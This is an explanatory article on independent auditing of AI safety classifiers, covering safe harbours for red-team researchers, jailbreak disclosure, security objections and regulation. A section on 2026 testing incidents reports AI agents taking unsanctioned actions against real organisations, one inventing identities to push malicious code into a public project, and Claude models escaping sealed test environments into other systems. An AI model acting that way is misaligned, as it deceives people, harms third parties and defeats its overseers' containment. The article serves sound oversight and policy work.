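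Anthropic already says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But each company wrote its own rules, and a conflict can arise without any payment. For example, Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

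### Testing without an invitation

Most outsiders have no testing agreement with a developer. Their test requests look like misuse and often break the terms of service, so the developer may close their accounts. They may also worry about a lawsuit or prosecution under computer misuse laws. The risk is greatest for careful testers, who use their own names and publish their methods.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers make two promises to good-faith safety researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect them from legal action by the company, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour is the research account in the table. Without it, a tester protected from lawsuits can still lose access after 40 requests.

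An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues favour targeted safe harbours that protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and that don't leave victims without anyone to hold liable. A developer could ask researchers to register their accounts in advance, report dangerous answers privately and then delete them.

A researcher who finds a miss also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, broadly scoped disclosure programmes, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system is important for jailbreaks because the same technique may work on several companies' models, and telling only one company leaves the others exposed.

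Software security has long used coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before publishing it. This suits jailbreaks fairly well but miss rates less well, because knowing that a safeguard misses 7% of certain requests gives an attacker little help, and users have a good reason to know it promptly. An auditor could publish the rate at once and hold back the requests that got through.

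### Security objections and the 2026 testing incidents

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Brundage and colleagues list the risks of sabotage and of leaked or stolen model weights and trade secrets, along with export controls that may bar foreign nationals from seeing some information. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry one company's secrets to another.

Classifier scores are especially risky to share because they show how close a request came to passing, which is also what an attacker would most like to know. The developer can reduce the risk by letting auditors use the scores only on its premises or on monitored devices. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for model weights, in which auditors can run any analysis they like but can't copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues say such an environment should also prevent the developer from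 watching the tests, since the developer could otherwise train the system on them.

Testing can cause harm, as AISI found in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents attack them, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

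In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. It ended all the runs within an hour, and also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

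AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. AISI is adding such monitoring and now requires a specific justification for internet access. It also plans to have METR review the incident.

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations that summer, according to its 31 August post. It had found that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

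These incidents are a reason to contain tests of unguarded models, but a weaker reason to refuse outside audits of a classifier, because many of the tests in the table don't need an agent on the open internet. An auditor can find out whether a classifier flags a request just by sending it. If the classifier misses one, the auditor can run the unguarded model in a sealed environment and read its output to judge how useful the answer was. Long cyber tasks are the exception because they require agents to act, so the quality of the containment matters as much as the design of the test.

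### What the rules require

In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its four assessments are part of fulfilling this commitment. A classifier gate is a safety control, so an auditor appointed under the accord could examine one. But the accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

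The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and by allowing the European Commission to appoint independent experts to examine a model. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers the risk of intentional misuse, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover it partly. None of the four sets a maximum miss rate for a safeguard.

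Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed private bodies, approved by the state, that would certify AI developers or their products. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither specified how an auditor should measure a classifier's accuracy.

A requirement to hire an auditor could therefore leave the miss rate unmeasured. A more useful rule would require the auditor to measure the miss rate on a private set of requests that the policy clearly forbids, break it down by severity and account type, and repeat the test whenever the classifier, threshold or routing changes. It would also let the auditor publish the results without the developer's approval.
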